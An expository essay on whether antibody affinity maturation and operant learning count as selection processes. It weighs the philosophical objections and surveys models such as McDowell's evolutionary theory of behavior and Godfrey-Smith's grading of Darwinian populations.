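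These experiments concern bursts and forced help, so they do not directly show that cells with better receptors mutate less. Merkenschlager, Pyo and colleagues tested this in *Regulated somatic hypermutation enhances antibody affinity maturation* (2025). They started from a theoretical model in which affinity maturation works best if high-affinity cells divide more but mutate less per division. As the model predicted, in mice given SARS-CoV-2 vaccines or a standard test antigen, cells with high-affinity antibodies spent less time in the early phases of the cell cycle and had lower mutation rates. AZoLifeSciences' *New Insights into How B Cells Strategically Clone High-Affinity Antibodies* (2025) reports that the team still has to confirm the findings in humans.

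### Matthen's condition on copying

In a commentary on the 2001 article, the philosopher Mohan Matthen argued that in Darwinian selection, feedback from the environment may change which variants enter the next round but may not alter the copying process. For example, wolves change which deer breed, but not how accurately a deer copies its genes. Matthen held that B cells break this condition.

The facts support him. Hypermutation begins only after antigen has activated a B cell, so the environment switches on the process that makes copying inaccurate. The 2025 studies provide further evidence by showing that a cell's success in the light zone affects both how many descendants it has and how much they mutate.

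The 2001 definition contains no such condition, so B cells meet it even if Matthen is right about them. Whether the definition should have included the condition is a separate question.

A better reply is that the condition excludes too much. Some bacteria copy their DNA less accurately when they are starving or their DNA is damaged. Their environment alters the copying process, and the effect is strongest in the cells that are doing badly, much as the less successful B cells in a germinal center mutate more per division. If this disqualified B cells, it would also disqualify the bacteria, yet nearly all biologists accept that bacteria evolve by natural selection.

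Matthen's condition does protect the important distinction between selection and instruction. In 1940 the chemist Linus Pauling proposed a form of instruction in which the antigen serves as a mold and the antibody's chain folds around it into a matching shape. Real antigens don't work this way. They affect when and how much a B cell mutates, but there is no sign that they make a helpful mutation more likely than a harmful one at the same spot. The mutated cells still have to be tested in the light zone to separate the helpful mutations from the rest.

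A weaker condition would therefore be more reasonable, one that lets the environment change the amount of variation but not steer new variants toward what it favors. B cells meet this condition. It is less clear whether neural network training could, since a gradient specifies the direction of each change as well as its size.

The pause matters even under the weaker condition, because selection alone does not explain how well affinity maturation works. In the simulations of Pae and colleagues, selection operated under both rules, but affinity maturation largely failed when cells mutated after every division. Good antibodies therefore depend partly on how the cell cycle limits copying errors, a mechanism that presumably evolved by ordinary selection among animals.

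The pause also brings B cells closer to the 2001 definition in one respect. If most of a successful cell's descendants had altered receptors, the cell would have many offspring but few copies. With the pause, a burst first copies the successful genes accurately and then varies them before the next test. The discovery of the pause therefore strengthens Matthen's objection, but it also makes affinity maturation a clearer example of replication, variation and interaction occurring in turn.

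### Heschl's objection about inheritance

The biologist Adolf Heschl objected in another commentary that nothing in the antibody response passes to the next generation of organisms. If a mouse's B cells evolve an excellent antibody against a virus, its pups inherit the same kinds of gene segments they would have inherited otherwise, and their own B cells have to join and mutate those segments again.

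Hull and colleagues had already accepted this fact in the article, where they describe the organism as a container for the immune response. In affinity maturation, the relevant generations are those of cells. Pae and colleagues found that B cells under constant stimulation in a dish divided about every 8.7 hours, so ten generations take less than four days. A mutation that arises in one generation passes to the next, which is the inheritance the definition requires. The container does not have to reproduce for its contents to evolve, as Spiegelman's RNA molecules did in a test tube.

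Heschl is right about what organisms inherit, even though a mother passes some antibodies to her young through the placenta or in milk. She passes on finished proteins, without the B cells or the joined genes that produced them. The young cannot copy these proteins, and the supply runs out within months.

His objection would succeed if Hull and colleagues claimed that the antibody response is part of the evolution of mice or humans in the way that running speed is part of the evolution of deer, but they do not. He is right that B cells are limited in what they can achieve. Their lineages end when the animal dies, so improvements can accumulate for at most one lifetime, and every new animal starts again from inherited segments. This may make B cells a lesser case on Godfrey-Smith's scale, but the 2001 definition sets no minimum length for a lineage. Years of mutation and selection are also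 enough to produce an antibody that works against many strains of HIV.

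## Does operant learning fit the definition?

Operant learning meets two of the three requirements of the 2001 definition fairly well, because an animal's actions vary and their consequences affect which kinds become more frequent. It is harder to show that operant learning meets the third requirement, replication. Something changes in a rat's brain when it learns to press a lever, but nobody has found a structure there that makes further structures like itself, whereas immunologists can identify the genes that a B cell copies when it divides.

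### Glenn's mapping

Glenn, the behavior analyst among the three authors, treats each response as an interactor. A lever press meets the environment as a single unit, since it either closes the switch or doesn't. The consequences of responses are the selecting environment, so food selects presses roughly as wolves select deer. A press lasts a fraction of a second and can't carry anything forward itself, but the nervous system retains the effects of selection. Food that follows a press slightly alters the rat's brain, which makes similar presses more likely, and over time the presses form a lineage.

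This requires a way to decide which presses are similar. A rat can close the switch with its left paw, its right paw or its nose, and Skinner counted all of these as one response because they have the same effect. *Behavior and the General Evolutionary Process* defends this practice by comparing it to how biologists identify genes. Biologists can't tell from the structure of DNA alone which pieces to call genes, so they identify them partly by their effects. On this view, the variants that compete are different ways of doing the same job. For example, an animal might catch termites with its fingers, a leaf or a stick, and these methods compete because using one means not using another at that moment.

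The mapping works best for shaping, in which a trainer rewards responses that come increasingly close to a goal. Suppose a rat's presses vary in force between 5 and 25 grams, and the trainer rewards only those above 20. The presses gradually become harder, until most are between 15 and 35 grams. The trainer can then demand 30 grams, which the rat never produced at the start. Each round begins with the range of presses that the previous round produced, so shaping can achieve more than selecting once from the original presses could. It has the repeated cycle that Hull and colleagues require, provided later presses count as descendants of earlier ones.

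The mapping of operant learning onto selection is weakest on replication. It identifies something that retains the effects of food, but a thing can retain an effect without copying anything, as a car door does when a collision dents it.

### Pigeons, variability and single neurons

Hull and colleagues supported the mapping with experiments on pigeons and single brain cells. Donald Blough recorded the intervals between a pigeon's pecks before and after a change in the schedule, the rule that determines when pecking earns food. The intervals varied under both schedules, and the mix of short and long ones changed when the schedule did. This is good evidence that the intervals vary and that their distribution responds to the environment.

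Longer intervals between pecks are not evidence that some intervals left more descendants than others. When a drummer follows a slower conductor, the gaps between beats still vary a little, but they all grow longer because the drummer has changed tempo. An interval is also an odd sort of trait because it belongs to a pair of pecks, whereas a deer's speed belongs to one deer.

In *Variability Is an Operant* (1985), Suzanne Page and Allen Neuringer studied whether consequences can affect variability itself. They had pigeons make sequences of eight pecks on two keys, which allows 256 different sequences. In the most demanding condition, a pigeon got food only if its sequence differed from each of its last 50. The pigeons produced highly varied sequences, which became much more repetitive when food came just as often but no longer depended on variety. Pigeons also learned to vary their pecks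 when the keys were one color and to repeat a fixed sequence when they were another.

These results suggest that consequences can raise or lower the amount of variation, much as an infection switches on mutation in B cells. But they fit the mapping less well than they seem to, because a sequence that has just earned food can't earn it again until the pigeon has made 50 others, so no particular sequence spreads. If anything was selected, it was a way of producing sequences, which is much harder to count than presses or pecks.

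Later researchers have questioned whether the pigeons learned to vary at all. Armando Machado reported in 1997 that pigeons' sequences became more variable when food depended on how often they switched keys, even though the sequences didn't have to differ. In a 2020 critical review, Kari Nergaard and Per Holth argued that the variability may be a by-product. Under a rule like Page and Neuringer's, food tends to follow sequences the bird has not done lately, while familiar ones go unrewarded, and withholding an expected reward is itself known to make behavior more variable. The comparison with equally frequent food rules out the amount of food as the explanation, but it doesn't control for which sequences the food followed. The pigeons clearly varied more, but consequences may have acted on simpler behavior, such as switching keys.

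The neuroscientist Larry Stein and his colleagues looked for reinforcement in single neurons. They kept slices of rat hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, alive in a dish. Whenever a chosen cell fired a burst of impulses, they applied a tiny amount of dopamine, a chemical the brain releases in response to rewards. The cell then fired bursts more often. Dopamine given regardless of the cell's activity did not have this effect, so the increase depended on the timing and not just on the drug.

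Stein's experiments produced something like operant learning in a single cell, which makes it more plausible that changes in the nervous system retain selected behavior. In a related experiment, Vivek Athalye and colleagues reported in 2018 that living mice produced a particular pattern of motor cortex activity more often when that pattern triggered stimulation of dopamine cells. Nothing multiplied in either case, and the change was in how one cell or one circuit behaved. Stein's cell did not leave daughter cells that also tended to burst, whereas a successful B cell leaves daughters that bind the same antigen.

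### Siblings or parent and child

The philosopher Todd Grantham based an objection on this gap. He argued that successive presses resemble each other as siblings do, not as parent and child do, because one neural structure produces all of them. Food modifies that structure between presses, but nothing copies it.

In one respect, a press is more like a parent than Grantham allows, because presses, unlike drops from a tap, affect later presses. If a hard press earns food, the next press is likely to be harder than it would otherwise have been. If the rat had instead pressed gently and earned nothing, the next press would have been different.

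But this influence depends on the food. A press that earns nothing does little to make similar presses more likely, so the food explains both why later presses resemble earlier ones and why one kind succeeds over another. In the 2001 definition these are separate processes, and the interaction biases a replication that could also have happened without it. A doe, for example, passes on her genes in the same way whether wolves are common or rare, and the wolves affect only how many fawns she has. In the rat there seems to be no separate replication for the food to bias.

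Copying can turn one thing into two, which is how a gene spreads through a herd. A neural structure that lasts from one press to the next is still one structure, even if each press alters it slightly. A defender of the mapping could call the structure a replicator and count each state as a slightly altered copy of the one before, but by that reasoning a pebble copies itself every second. Unless someone finds copying inside the brain, Grantham's objection succeeds, and the rat's improvement is transformational change.

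### How to cut up a sequence

Samir Okasha, a philosopher of biology, asked how anyone could tell whether a population of responses had evolved. Suppose an animal can do either A or B, and does AABBA BAABB AAAAA BBBBB. In blocks of five, as printed here, the share of As goes from 60 percent to 40, then to 100 and finally to 0. In blocks of ten, it stays at 50 percent. In blocks of four, it is 50, 75, 50, 75 and 0 percent. Whether evolution occurred therefore depends on how an observer divides the sequence.

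*Behavior and the General Evolutionary Process* gives a partial answer. A sampling period should be long enough to provide an adequate sample, but short enough that the mix of behavior changes much less within a period than between periods. This rules out the blocks of ten, because the second one switches from all As to all Bs halfway through. It doesn't fully justify the blocks of five, since five responses are too few to give a reliable frequency. In Okasha's short sequence, no block size is clearly right. But an experiment can record thousands of pecks under each schedule, and most sensible ways of dividing a record that long will lead to the same conclusion about whether the pigeon's behavior changed.

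Biologists face a milder version of the problem. Deer are born and die throughout the year, so a herd's make-up depends slightly on the date of the count. But the date does not affect which fawn came from which doe, so a biologist can trace descent instead of comparing totals. If responses had parents, a behavior analyst could do the same, and Okasha's sequence would be no more of a problem than the timing of a deer count. A longer record therefore resolves the practical part of his objection but not the deeper part, which depends on whether Grantham is right about descent.

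### One response at a time

John Pepper and Thorbjørn Knudsen argued that variants cannot be differentially copied if they occur one at a time. In a herd, one doe can have three fawns while another has none. But only one response can come next after a lever press, so a press can't have more immediate successors than any other response.

They supported the argument with the example of a bird that replaces its feathers every year. Each new plumage resembles the last, with small differences, and conditions such as diet can affect it. If a sequence of similar things shaped by the environment were enough for selection, the yearly molt would count, but hardly anyone would say that a bird's plumage evolves by selection during its lifetime.

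Hull, Langman and Glenn replied that sequential cases count as selection, at least as a limiting case. One reason to agree is that kinds of response can differ in how often they recur, even though each single response is followed immediately by only one other. In an hour, a rat might press a lever 300 times and groom itself 20 times. Population size is also a matter of degree. If a herd of a thousand can undergo selection, so can a herd of ten, and it may seem arbitrary to exclude a herd of one.

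However, selection disappears at that limit, where the population has only one member. A flowerpot might have room for one plant, which dies each year and leaves one seed that grows in its place. The plants may change over the years as mutations arise, but not because some leave more offspring than others, since every plant leaves exactly one. Mutation and inheritance remain, but variants no longer compete. A population of one can therefore be a limiting case of selection without being an example of it.

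The reply would be much stronger if several variants existed at once and the animal's next response were one of them. These variants would have to be possible responses, stored somehow in the brain, since an animal can't perform many actions at the same time.

### McDowell's population of potential behaviors

In 2004 the psychologist J. J. McDowell built such a population in a computer. As Emory University, where McDowell has his laboratory, describes the theory, three rules (selection, reproduction and mutation) operate on a population of potential behaviors. Each behavior has a genotype, which is a string of ten binary digits, and a phenotype, which is the whole number that the string represents. Ten binary digits can represent any number from 0 to 1,023. A typical simulation has 100 behaviors and treats one range of numbers, such as 471 to 511, as presses of a lever. It then repeats the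 following cycle:

1. The program picks one of the 100 behaviors at random, and the virtual animal performs it.
2. If the behavior is a lever press and food is available, the animal gets the food.
3. The program chooses parents for the next generation. After food, behaviors with numbers close to the rewarded one are the most likely to become parents. Without food, every behavior has the same chance.
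4. Each pair of parents produces a child, which takes each of its ten digits at random from one parent or the other. A hundred children replace the old population.
5. The program mutates a small fraction of the children by flipping one digit in each.

For example, suppose the parents are 480, which is 0111100000 in binary, and 500, which is 0111110100. They differ in only two digits, so before mutation their child must be 480, 484, 496 or 500, all of which are lever presses. Mutation can have a small or a large effect. Flipping the last digit of 480 gives 481, but flipping the first gives 992, which is far outside the range of lever presses.

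Food therefore makes lever presses more common in the population, and the program becomes more likely to pick a lever press in the next cycle. When food stops, random choice of parents and mutation gradually spread the population out again. Within the simulation, this answers the objections about copying and numbers, because behaviors exist side by side, some have more children than others, and the children get their digits from their parents.

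McDowell compared the results with matching theory, a family of equations that Richard Herrnstein and later researchers developed to describe how animals distribute their behavior. The tests usually involve random-interval schedules, in which food becomes available at unpredictable times and the next suitable response collects it. With one lever, the equation is *B = kR / (R + r)*, where *B* is the rate of pressing, *R* is the rate of food, *k* is the maximum rate that pressing approaches as food becomes more frequent, and *r* is the rate of food at which the animal presses at half of *k*. If *k* is 100 presses a minute and *r* is 20 pellets an hour, the animal presses 50 times a minute for 20 pellets an hour, 75 times for 60 pellets and 90 times for 180, so the curve rises steeply at first and then levels off. According to *Some Characteristics and Arguments in Favor of a Science of Machine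 Behavior*, responding in the 2004 simulations closely followed this curve, and under certain conditions it was also consistent with earlier data from rats.

Under strict matching, an animal with two levers divides its presses between them in the same proportion as the food it gets from each. Real animals usually favor the richer lever a little less. Their ratio of presses is close to the ratio of food raised to a power of about 0.8, so a lever that provides four times as much food gets about three times as many presses (4^0.8 ≈ 3). McDowell's virtual animals also produce powers near 0.8. McDowell's Lab describes the matching equations as emergent, because the rules of selection, reproduction and mutation don't contain them. In 2013 McDowell wrote that the model's behavior conformed exactly, without systematic error, to every matching equation that experiments had supported.

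Much of this work concerns behavior that has settled under a constant schedule. Chi (2019), in *Monkey See Computer Do*, compared the model with two rhesus monkeys in an environment that switched among 33 pairs of schedules without any signal. This is a more demanding comparison, because a model can match an animal's settled preferences without matching how the animal reaches them.

### What a good fit can show

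The fit is impressive for such a simple model, and it shows that selection among potential behaviors could produce the patterns psychologists observe. It doesn't show that animals contain a population of potential behaviors, because very different mechanisms can produce behavior that fits the same equations. In 2006 Yonatan Loewenstein and Sebastian Seung proved that matching is a general outcome of learning in which connections between brain cells change according to the covariance between reward and neural activity (how much the two rise and fall together). Connections in such a network become stronger or weaker, but none is a copy of another.

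*Approximating McDowell's Evolutionary Theory of Behavior Dynamics with Stochastic Neural Networks* made a more direct comparison by testing neural networks against twelve quantitative findings about behavior. At first the networks' results differed from those of McDowell's model. The difference involved drift. When there is no food, parents in the model are chosen at random, so some behaviors become common by luck, and this drift produced important features of the model's output. Adding a small amount of reinforcement at every time step, whatever the network had done, approximated the effects of drift, and one of the networks then produced behavior that converged with the model's.

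This result makes the fit of McDowell's model to behavior considerably weaker evidence for replicators. With one extra source of reinforcement, a network with no population of strings could imitate the patterns that drift produced, so those patterns aren't good evidence for a population. The study doesn't show that McDowell is wrong about animals, but choosing between the two mechanisms requires evidence from inside the brain, not just more records of behavior.

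Even if animals contained McDowell's population, it would fit the 2001 definition imperfectly. In each cycle the virtual animal performs one behavior, and the other 99 never meet the environment. After food, whether they become parents depends on how closely they resemble the one performed. It is as if wolves chased one deer and, when it escaped, every deer of about the same speed had more fawns. An interactor is supposed to affect replication by interacting with the environment itself, but in the model the result of one behavior determines whether the others reproduce. Defenders could argue that the environment samples the whole population over many cycles, but that is looser than what Hull and colleagues describe.

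To establish that operant learning involves real replicators, researchers would have to find many brain structures that each represent a possible response, and show that the successful ones cause more like themselves to form. In Stein's experiments, a cell changed its activity, which we would also expect from the neural networks.

### Borgstede and Eggert's theory

In *The formal foundation of an evolutionary theory of reinforcement*, Borgstede and Eggert (2021) started from the Price equation rather than a model of the brain. The equation is an identity that splits change in a population's average trait value into a selection part and a transmission part, and they extended it to cover learning within an individual. *Why Do Individuals Seek Information?* explains that earlier formal theories of behavioral selection relied on an analogy between learning and natural selection without connecting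 the two. Other theories explained learning as a product of natural selection but did not describe learning itself as selection. Borgstede and Eggert wanted one theory that described learning as selection and also explained it as a product of natural selection.

They connect the two levels by treating reinforcers as statistical predictors of evolutionary fitness. Food reinforces behavior because, in general, animals that get more food survive and reproduce better. The prediction depends on context, since a meal matters more to a starving rat than to a full one. It can also fail. Rats will work for saccharin, which is sweet but has no calories, and this makes sense if sweet foods were usually nourishing in their ancestors' environment.

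The learning part of the theory is an equation: *change in average behavior = reinforcing power × covariance of behavior and reinforcer + everything else*. Reinforcing power is the slope that relates the reinforcer to fitness. Suppose a rat presses 10, 20 and 30 times a minute in three sessions and gets 1, 2 and 3 pellets a minute. The covariance is the average product of the two quantities' distances from their means, here (10 × 1 + 0 × 0 + 10 × 1) / 3, or about 6.7. With a reinforcing power of 0.3, chosen for illustration, the covariance term raises the average from 20 presses a minute to 22. If the rat got 2 pellets a minute however much it pressed, the covariance would be zero and this term would not change the average. The same reasoning applies to Stein's neurons, which burst more often only when the dopamine depended on their bursts.

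The theory gives a precise meaning to the claim that consequences select behavior, and it explains why some consequences are reinforcing, which McDowell's rules assume. But it doesn't supply the missing replicators. Calculating the covariance requires only a set of occasions on which behavior and reinforcement vary, so it doesn't matter whether the second session descended from the first or the same altered brain produced both. Effects that don't fit the selection part go into "everything else", so the equation can hold whatever the mechanism is. Okasha's difficulty also applies here, because someone has to decide how long an occasion lasts before calculating the covariance.

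The original theory was also limited to populations whose members are all alike, so applying it to one real rat meant imagining a population of identical rats. *Behavioral selection in structured populations* (Borgstede, 2024) extended the theory to differences between individuals by dividing the population into uniform groups. The extension weights each animal's fitness by the reproductive value of its group, which is roughly how much a member is expected to contribute to future generations. A young adult, for example, usually has a higher reproductive value than an animal near the end of its life. This weighting makes the theory easier to apply to real data, which always include differences between individuals. However, the groups consist of whole animals, so the extension leaves open whether a single animal contains a population of responses that reproduce.

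### Behavior without separate responses

The objections all assume that behavior comes in separate units, such as presses or the letters in Okasha's sequence. Baum has long preferred to divide behavior into activities that take up time. *Behavior, Process, and Evolution in the Multiscale Molar Paradigm* (Baum, 2026) goes further by combining evolutionary theory with the view that the world consists entirely of processes, with no objects or events. On this view, a species is a process, as is each of its members, and behavior consists of extended activities that ultimately promote survival and reproduction.

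On this view, a press is only a short stretch of a longer activity, so it makes little sense to ask whether one press is the parent or the sibling of the next. Learning changes how an animal divides its time. A rat might go from spending 10 minutes of each hour at the lever to spending 40, leaving less time for grooming and exploring. Activities compete for a limited amount of time, as variants compete in a population of constant size, and this competition doesn't require several responses at the same instant.

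This avoids Pepper and Knudsen's demand for simultaneous variants, but it makes the 2001 definition harder to meet. An activity that expands from 10 minutes to 40 has grown without replicating, just as a tree can spread and take light from its neighbors without producing a seedling. Baum can accept this because he requires recurrence rather than replication. Hull and colleagues require replication, so they can't accept it unless they can say what one stretch of lever pressing copies from another.

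## What makes a Darwinian population, according to Godfrey-Smith?

Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, defines a Darwinian population as a collection of things that vary, reproduce at different rates and have offspring that resemble them. Like his 2001 commentary, this definition requires heredity but not copying. He deliberately made it easy to meet. The book's harder question is what else a population needs before selection can produce something as complex as an eye.

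### The minimal concept

Godfrey-Smith calls the members of a Darwinian population Darwinian individuals. They include organisms, and can also include cells, chromosomes and groups of animals. Hull, Langman and Glenn explained selection with two kinds of thing, replicators and interactors, whereas Godfrey-Smith needs only one, individuals that vary, reproduce and pass on their traits.

Godfrey-Smith defends this simplification against Dawkins, who held that evolution requires replicators. Human height could evolve even if no two people were ever equally tall, as long as children were closer in height to their parents than to other people. He also imagines organisms whose genes direct the making of proteins and then dissolve. Just before reproducing, the organisms rebuild the genes from the proteins. Such organisms could evolve even though no unbroken chain of DNA copies would link parents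 to offspring. He agrees that the chemistry is probably impossible, but the example concerns what selection requires in principle.

The definition includes populations that will never change much. The philosopher Kim Sterelny gives the example of a worker ant's cells in Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues' *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2011), an exchange in which Godfrey-Smith answered Sterelny and two other critics of his book of the same title. The cells divide, daughter cells resemble their mothers, and some mutations affect how well a cell reproduces. They clearly form a Darwinian population, but only a minimal one, because its potential for change is very limited.

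Paradigm populations can produce complex new adaptations. Marginal cases only partly meet the basic conditions. For example, when some wolves leave a pack and start another, it is unclear whether the pack has reproduced or only the wolves have.

### Why grade populations?

Lewontin's own example of bacteria is a problem for his list of conditions. Every cell in both strains divides into two, so no cell has more offspring than any other, and the faster strain takes over only because its cells divide sooner. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, had already discussed problems caused by the mix of ages in a population and concluded that one should read such lists as idealizations.

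On this view, Lewontin's conditions describe a simple kind of system, and biologists can understand more complicated populations by how closely they resemble it. Biologists then don't have to decide whether wolf packs cross some threshold for reproduction. A population's resemblance to the simple system can also change over time. Packs might be a marginal case at one time and become a clear case much later, if they grew more tightly organized and began to found new packs regularly. The drawback of this approach is that the question "Is this selection?" may not have a yes-or-no answer.

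### Five features of a population

Godfrey-Smith names five features that distinguish paradigm populations from others. Each can in principle be scored from 0 to 1, so every population has a position in an abstract space. His diagrams show three features at a time. He acknowledges that the features are hard to measure, so the scores are useful for comparing populations but should not be treated as data.

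Fidelity of heredity (H) is how closely offspring resemble their parents. It is high in bacteria, which copy their DNA very accurately, and it was probably low when life began. If a molecule has 1,000 units and each is copied correctly 99 percent of the time, only about one copy in 23,000 will have no errors. At 99.99 percent accuracy, about 90 percent of copies will have none. When errors are too frequent, they destroy improvements faster than selection can accumulate them, which biologists call an error catastrophe. But H can also be too high, since perfect inheritance would produce no new variants.

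Abundance of variation (V) is the supply of differences for selection to act on. It is high in HIV, which copies its genes so inaccurately that one patient can carry a large range of variants. It is low in an orchard of Red Delicious apple trees, because growers propagated the whole variety by cuttings from a single tree in Iowa.

The smoothness of the fitness landscape (C, for continuity) is the extent to which small changes in an organism make small changes in its fitness. A well-known model of how the eye evolved assumes a high C, with each slight gain in sharpness bringing a slight advantage. C is low where similar individuals differ greatly in fitness. Some RNA molecules, for example, work only if two of their letters pair with each other. Changing one letter spoils the molecule, and a matching change to the other can restore it. A population can therefore move from one working pair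 to another only through molecules that don't work, or if both changes happen at once.

Competition for reproduction, which Godfrey-Smith labels α (alpha), is the extent to which one individual's success reduces the success of others. It is high among seabirds on a cliff with too few nesting ledges, since a pair that gains a ledge takes it from another pair. It is low between the possums on Black Mountain and those on Mount Ainslie, because a stretch of city separates the two Canberra hills. Alpha is also low among the bacteria in Lewontin's plentiful broth, so they are far from the paradigm in this respect.

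The last feature (S) is how much differences in reproduction depend on intrinsic properties, which are those that do not depend on the existence or arrangement of other things. A deer's muscles are intrinsic to it, but its distance from the nearest wolf is not. S is high when wolves catch certain deer because they are slow, and low when lightning kills one of two nearly identical animals and the other raises a large family.

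Heredity alone does not make up for a low S, which means that differences in reproduction depend little on the organisms' intrinsic features. Possums tend to settle near their birthplace, so a possum in a good spot passes on its location, and over time more of the population will live there. But this only changes where the possums live and gives them no new abilities.

Burian (2010) considers S crucial to Godfrey-Smith's new analysis of drift. Godfrey-Smith places selection and drift in the same space, whereas many biologists treat them as two separate forces. On his account, what people call drift is mostly change in populations where S and C are low. For instance, S is low if a gale kills moths regardless of their color, and it rises as color has more effect on which moths survive.

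### What counts as reproduction

Three of the five features presuppose that one can tell when something has reproduced and what its offspring are. Ordinarily, reproduction means that one or more parents cause a new individual of the same kind to exist. Godfrey-Smith shows that every part of this description runs into trouble:

- It can be unclear whether an individual is new. Hundreds of quaking aspens may grow from one root system, so a new trunk could be an offspring or just more of the same tree.
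- Offspring may look nothing like their parents. A leafy fern releases spores that grow into small, flat plants, and these produce leafy ferns again.
- Parents may contribute no material. HIV makes an infected cell build new virus particles, but apart from accidental recycling, none of the old particle ends up in the new ones.

The philosopher James Griesemer held that offspring must be made partly from their parents' material. Godfrey-Smith rejects this requirement because HIV clearly evolves without meeting it.

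Some biologists have tried to separate reproduction from growth by requiring offspring to be genetically new. Dandelions often make seeds without sex, and in 1977 the ecologist Daniel Janzen argued that all the plants from such seeds are parts of one scattered dandelion, which resembles a large tree without a trunk. This view would imply that a bacterium does not reproduce when it divides unless it mutates substantially, yet dividing bacteria evolve by natural selection.

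Genetic sameness is also only approximate. Godfrey-Smith uses a rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ mutations per DNA letter per cell division. A human cell has about 6 × 10⁹ letters, which gives an average of 1.8 mutations per division. Two cells whose common ancestor lived 40 divisions ago would differ at about 2 × 40 × 1.8 = 144 letters. If genetic novelty made a new individual, a human body would contain a great many individuals.

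Godfrey-Smith's standard is permissive. Strawberry plants send out runners that grow into further plants. If these plants vary, differ in how many new plants they produce and pass on their distinctive traits, they meet the requirements for Darwinian change, whether or not a botanist would call the process growth rather than reproduction.

### Three kinds of reproducer

In the textbook chapter *Individuals*, Godfrey-Smith divides reproducers by where their reproductive machinery is and what they are made of. A simple reproducer, such as a bacterium, contains the machinery it uses to reproduce. A collective reproducer, such as an animal or a bee colony, has parts that can themselves reproduce. A scaffolded reproducer, such as a gene or a virus, depends on machinery outside itself. The categories have no sharp boundaries. A human cell, for example, is mostly a simple reproducer, but its mitochondria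 descend from free-living bacteria and still multiply partly on their own schedule.

Scaffolded reproducers are fragile because they cannot reproduce without outside machinery, but they can still be paradigm cases of evolution. Godfrey-Smith counts HIV as one, even though it depends entirely on its host's cells to reproduce.

It is often hard to tell whether a collective has reproduced or only its parts have. Godfrey-Smith grades collectives on three further features, one of which is the bottleneck, a narrow stage between generations. Humans pass through a bottleneck of one cell, whereas a buffalo herd that splits in two has hardly any bottleneck. An aspen sending up a new trunk from its roots is in between, because the shoot starts from more than one cell but far fewer than it will eventually have. Bottlenecks matter for evolution because growth has to start again, so a mutation in the first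 cell can affect the whole body.

A collective also reproduces more clearly as a unit when only some of its parts can start a new one. Mammals have a germ line, the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm, and in honeybee colonies the queen and the drones reproduce while the workers generally don't. An oak is much less specialized in this way, since all its branches can produce flowers. Integration, the last of the three, is how far the parts depend on one another and divide up their work, which is high in a mammal and low in a school of fish.

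A bottleneck, reproductive specialization and integration do not always occur together. Each colony of the green alga *Volvox carteri* starts from a single cell and has specialized reproductive cells, but is less integrated than an animal's body. Slime molds have some reproductive specialization but no bottleneck, because each one forms from many separate cells that gather from the soil.

As a collective becomes a clearer reproducer, its parts usually become less able to evolve on their own, which Godfrey-Smith calls de-Darwinization. For example, the cells of a body are genetically very similar because they all come from one cell (a bottleneck), and most cells' descendants die with the body because only the germ line passes cells to the next generation.

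*Individuals* also explains why reproduction, in the sense that matters for evolution, has to allow multiplication as well as the replacement of one thing by a similar one. A caterpillar becomes a butterfly through a drastic narrowing, in which many of its cells die, but one caterpillar can become only one butterfly. If every parent in a population could have at most one offspring, differences in fitness could arise only because some had none, and the population would keep shrinking.

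### Explaining how common a trait is and how it arose

The main reason for ranking populations is that selection can explain different things in different populations. In *Evolution and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith distinguishes two kinds of explanation, adapting terms from the philosopher Karen Neander. A distribution explanation starts from the existing variants and accounts for how common each one is. For example, bird predation explains why dark moths became rare. An origin explanation accounts for how a population came to contain any individuals of a certain kind.

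Selection also helps explain how new variants originate, because spreading one useful mutation makes a second more likely to arise alongside it. De Vries's comparison of selection to a sieve leaves out this effect.

Nearly any Darwinian population can support distribution explanations, which account for how common existing traits are. Origin explanations account for how traits arose in the first place, and for complex traits they require many rounds of selection that build on one another. If the fidelity of heredity (H) is low, offspring lose the first improvement before the next one arises. If variation (V) is scarce, the next improvement may never arise. If the continuity of the fitness landscape (C) is low, the intermediate stages are no better than what came before, so selection doesn't spread them. If reproductive differences depend little on intrinsic character (S), the variants that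 spread may owe their success to location or luck, and further mutations cannot build on either.

The contribution of competition is less obvious. As the fast strain in Lewontin's broth multiplies, a further mutation in it becomes more likely, even if its growth doesn't harm the slow strain. But space or food eventually runs short, and then a new variant can become common only by displacing others, so a long series of improvements will usually involve competition.

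A proposal by the biologist David Queller, another critic in Dennett and colleagues, is a good test of the distinction, though he didn't intend it as one. He argued that genes form Darwinian populations too, and that the individuals should usually be single letters of DNA, with a separate population for each site. This makes genes easy to count. Godfrey-Smith replied that each population would then have only four kinds of member: A, C, G and T. Once all four exist at a site, nothing new can appear there, so selection at that site can explain only how common each letter is. S would also be low in many cases, because a letter's success depends heavily on the letters around it.

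Eyes evolved through changes in DNA letters, but explaining their origin requires considering larger units, in which successive changes can combine. Longer stretches of DNA can gain new abilities step by step, but they often have no clear boundaries, because sexual reproduction cuts and rejoins them at different places. Godfrey-Smith therefore treats most genes as marginal Darwinian individuals. He makes exceptions for some stretches of DNA that stay together and spread while harming the organism.

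*The Negative View of Natural Selection* discusses the view that selection can explain how a trait originated in a population, but never why a particular animal has it. On this view, selection might explain how there came to be fast deer but not why this deer is fast, just as Sober's admission test does not explain how any child in the classroom learned to read.

### Ants, acacias and beavers

Sterelny argued that marginal populations sometimes produce impressive adaptations. Bullhorn acacias grow hollow structures in which ants live, and the ants guard the tree. The tree and its ants look like a single well-adapted unit, but they do not reproduce as one. Acacias have acacia offspring, ants have ant offspring, and a young tree usually acquires ants unrelated to those on its parent. If a poor candidate for a Darwinian individual can be this well adapted, the ranking seems to fail at its main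 purpose, which is to identify the populations that can produce such adaptations.

Godfrey-Smith replied by dividing origin explanations into two kinds. In a direct explanation, a single population changes until it contains new kinds of individual. In a co-evolutionary one, two or more populations evolve, each as part of the other's environment, and their members combine into something new. The acacias and the ants are both good Darwinian populations, and together they explain the combination. He added that if the ants began to protect their tree's seedlings and sent part of the colony to live on them, the combination might in time become a Darwinian individual itself. He would then expect it to become more complex. At present the interests of the ants and the trees can diverge sharply. One ant species removes nearly all of its tree's buds, which effectively sterilizes the tree.

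The reply works, but it makes the ranking harder to use. A thing's complexity doesn't show that things of its kind form a paradigm population, because other populations may have produced that complexity.

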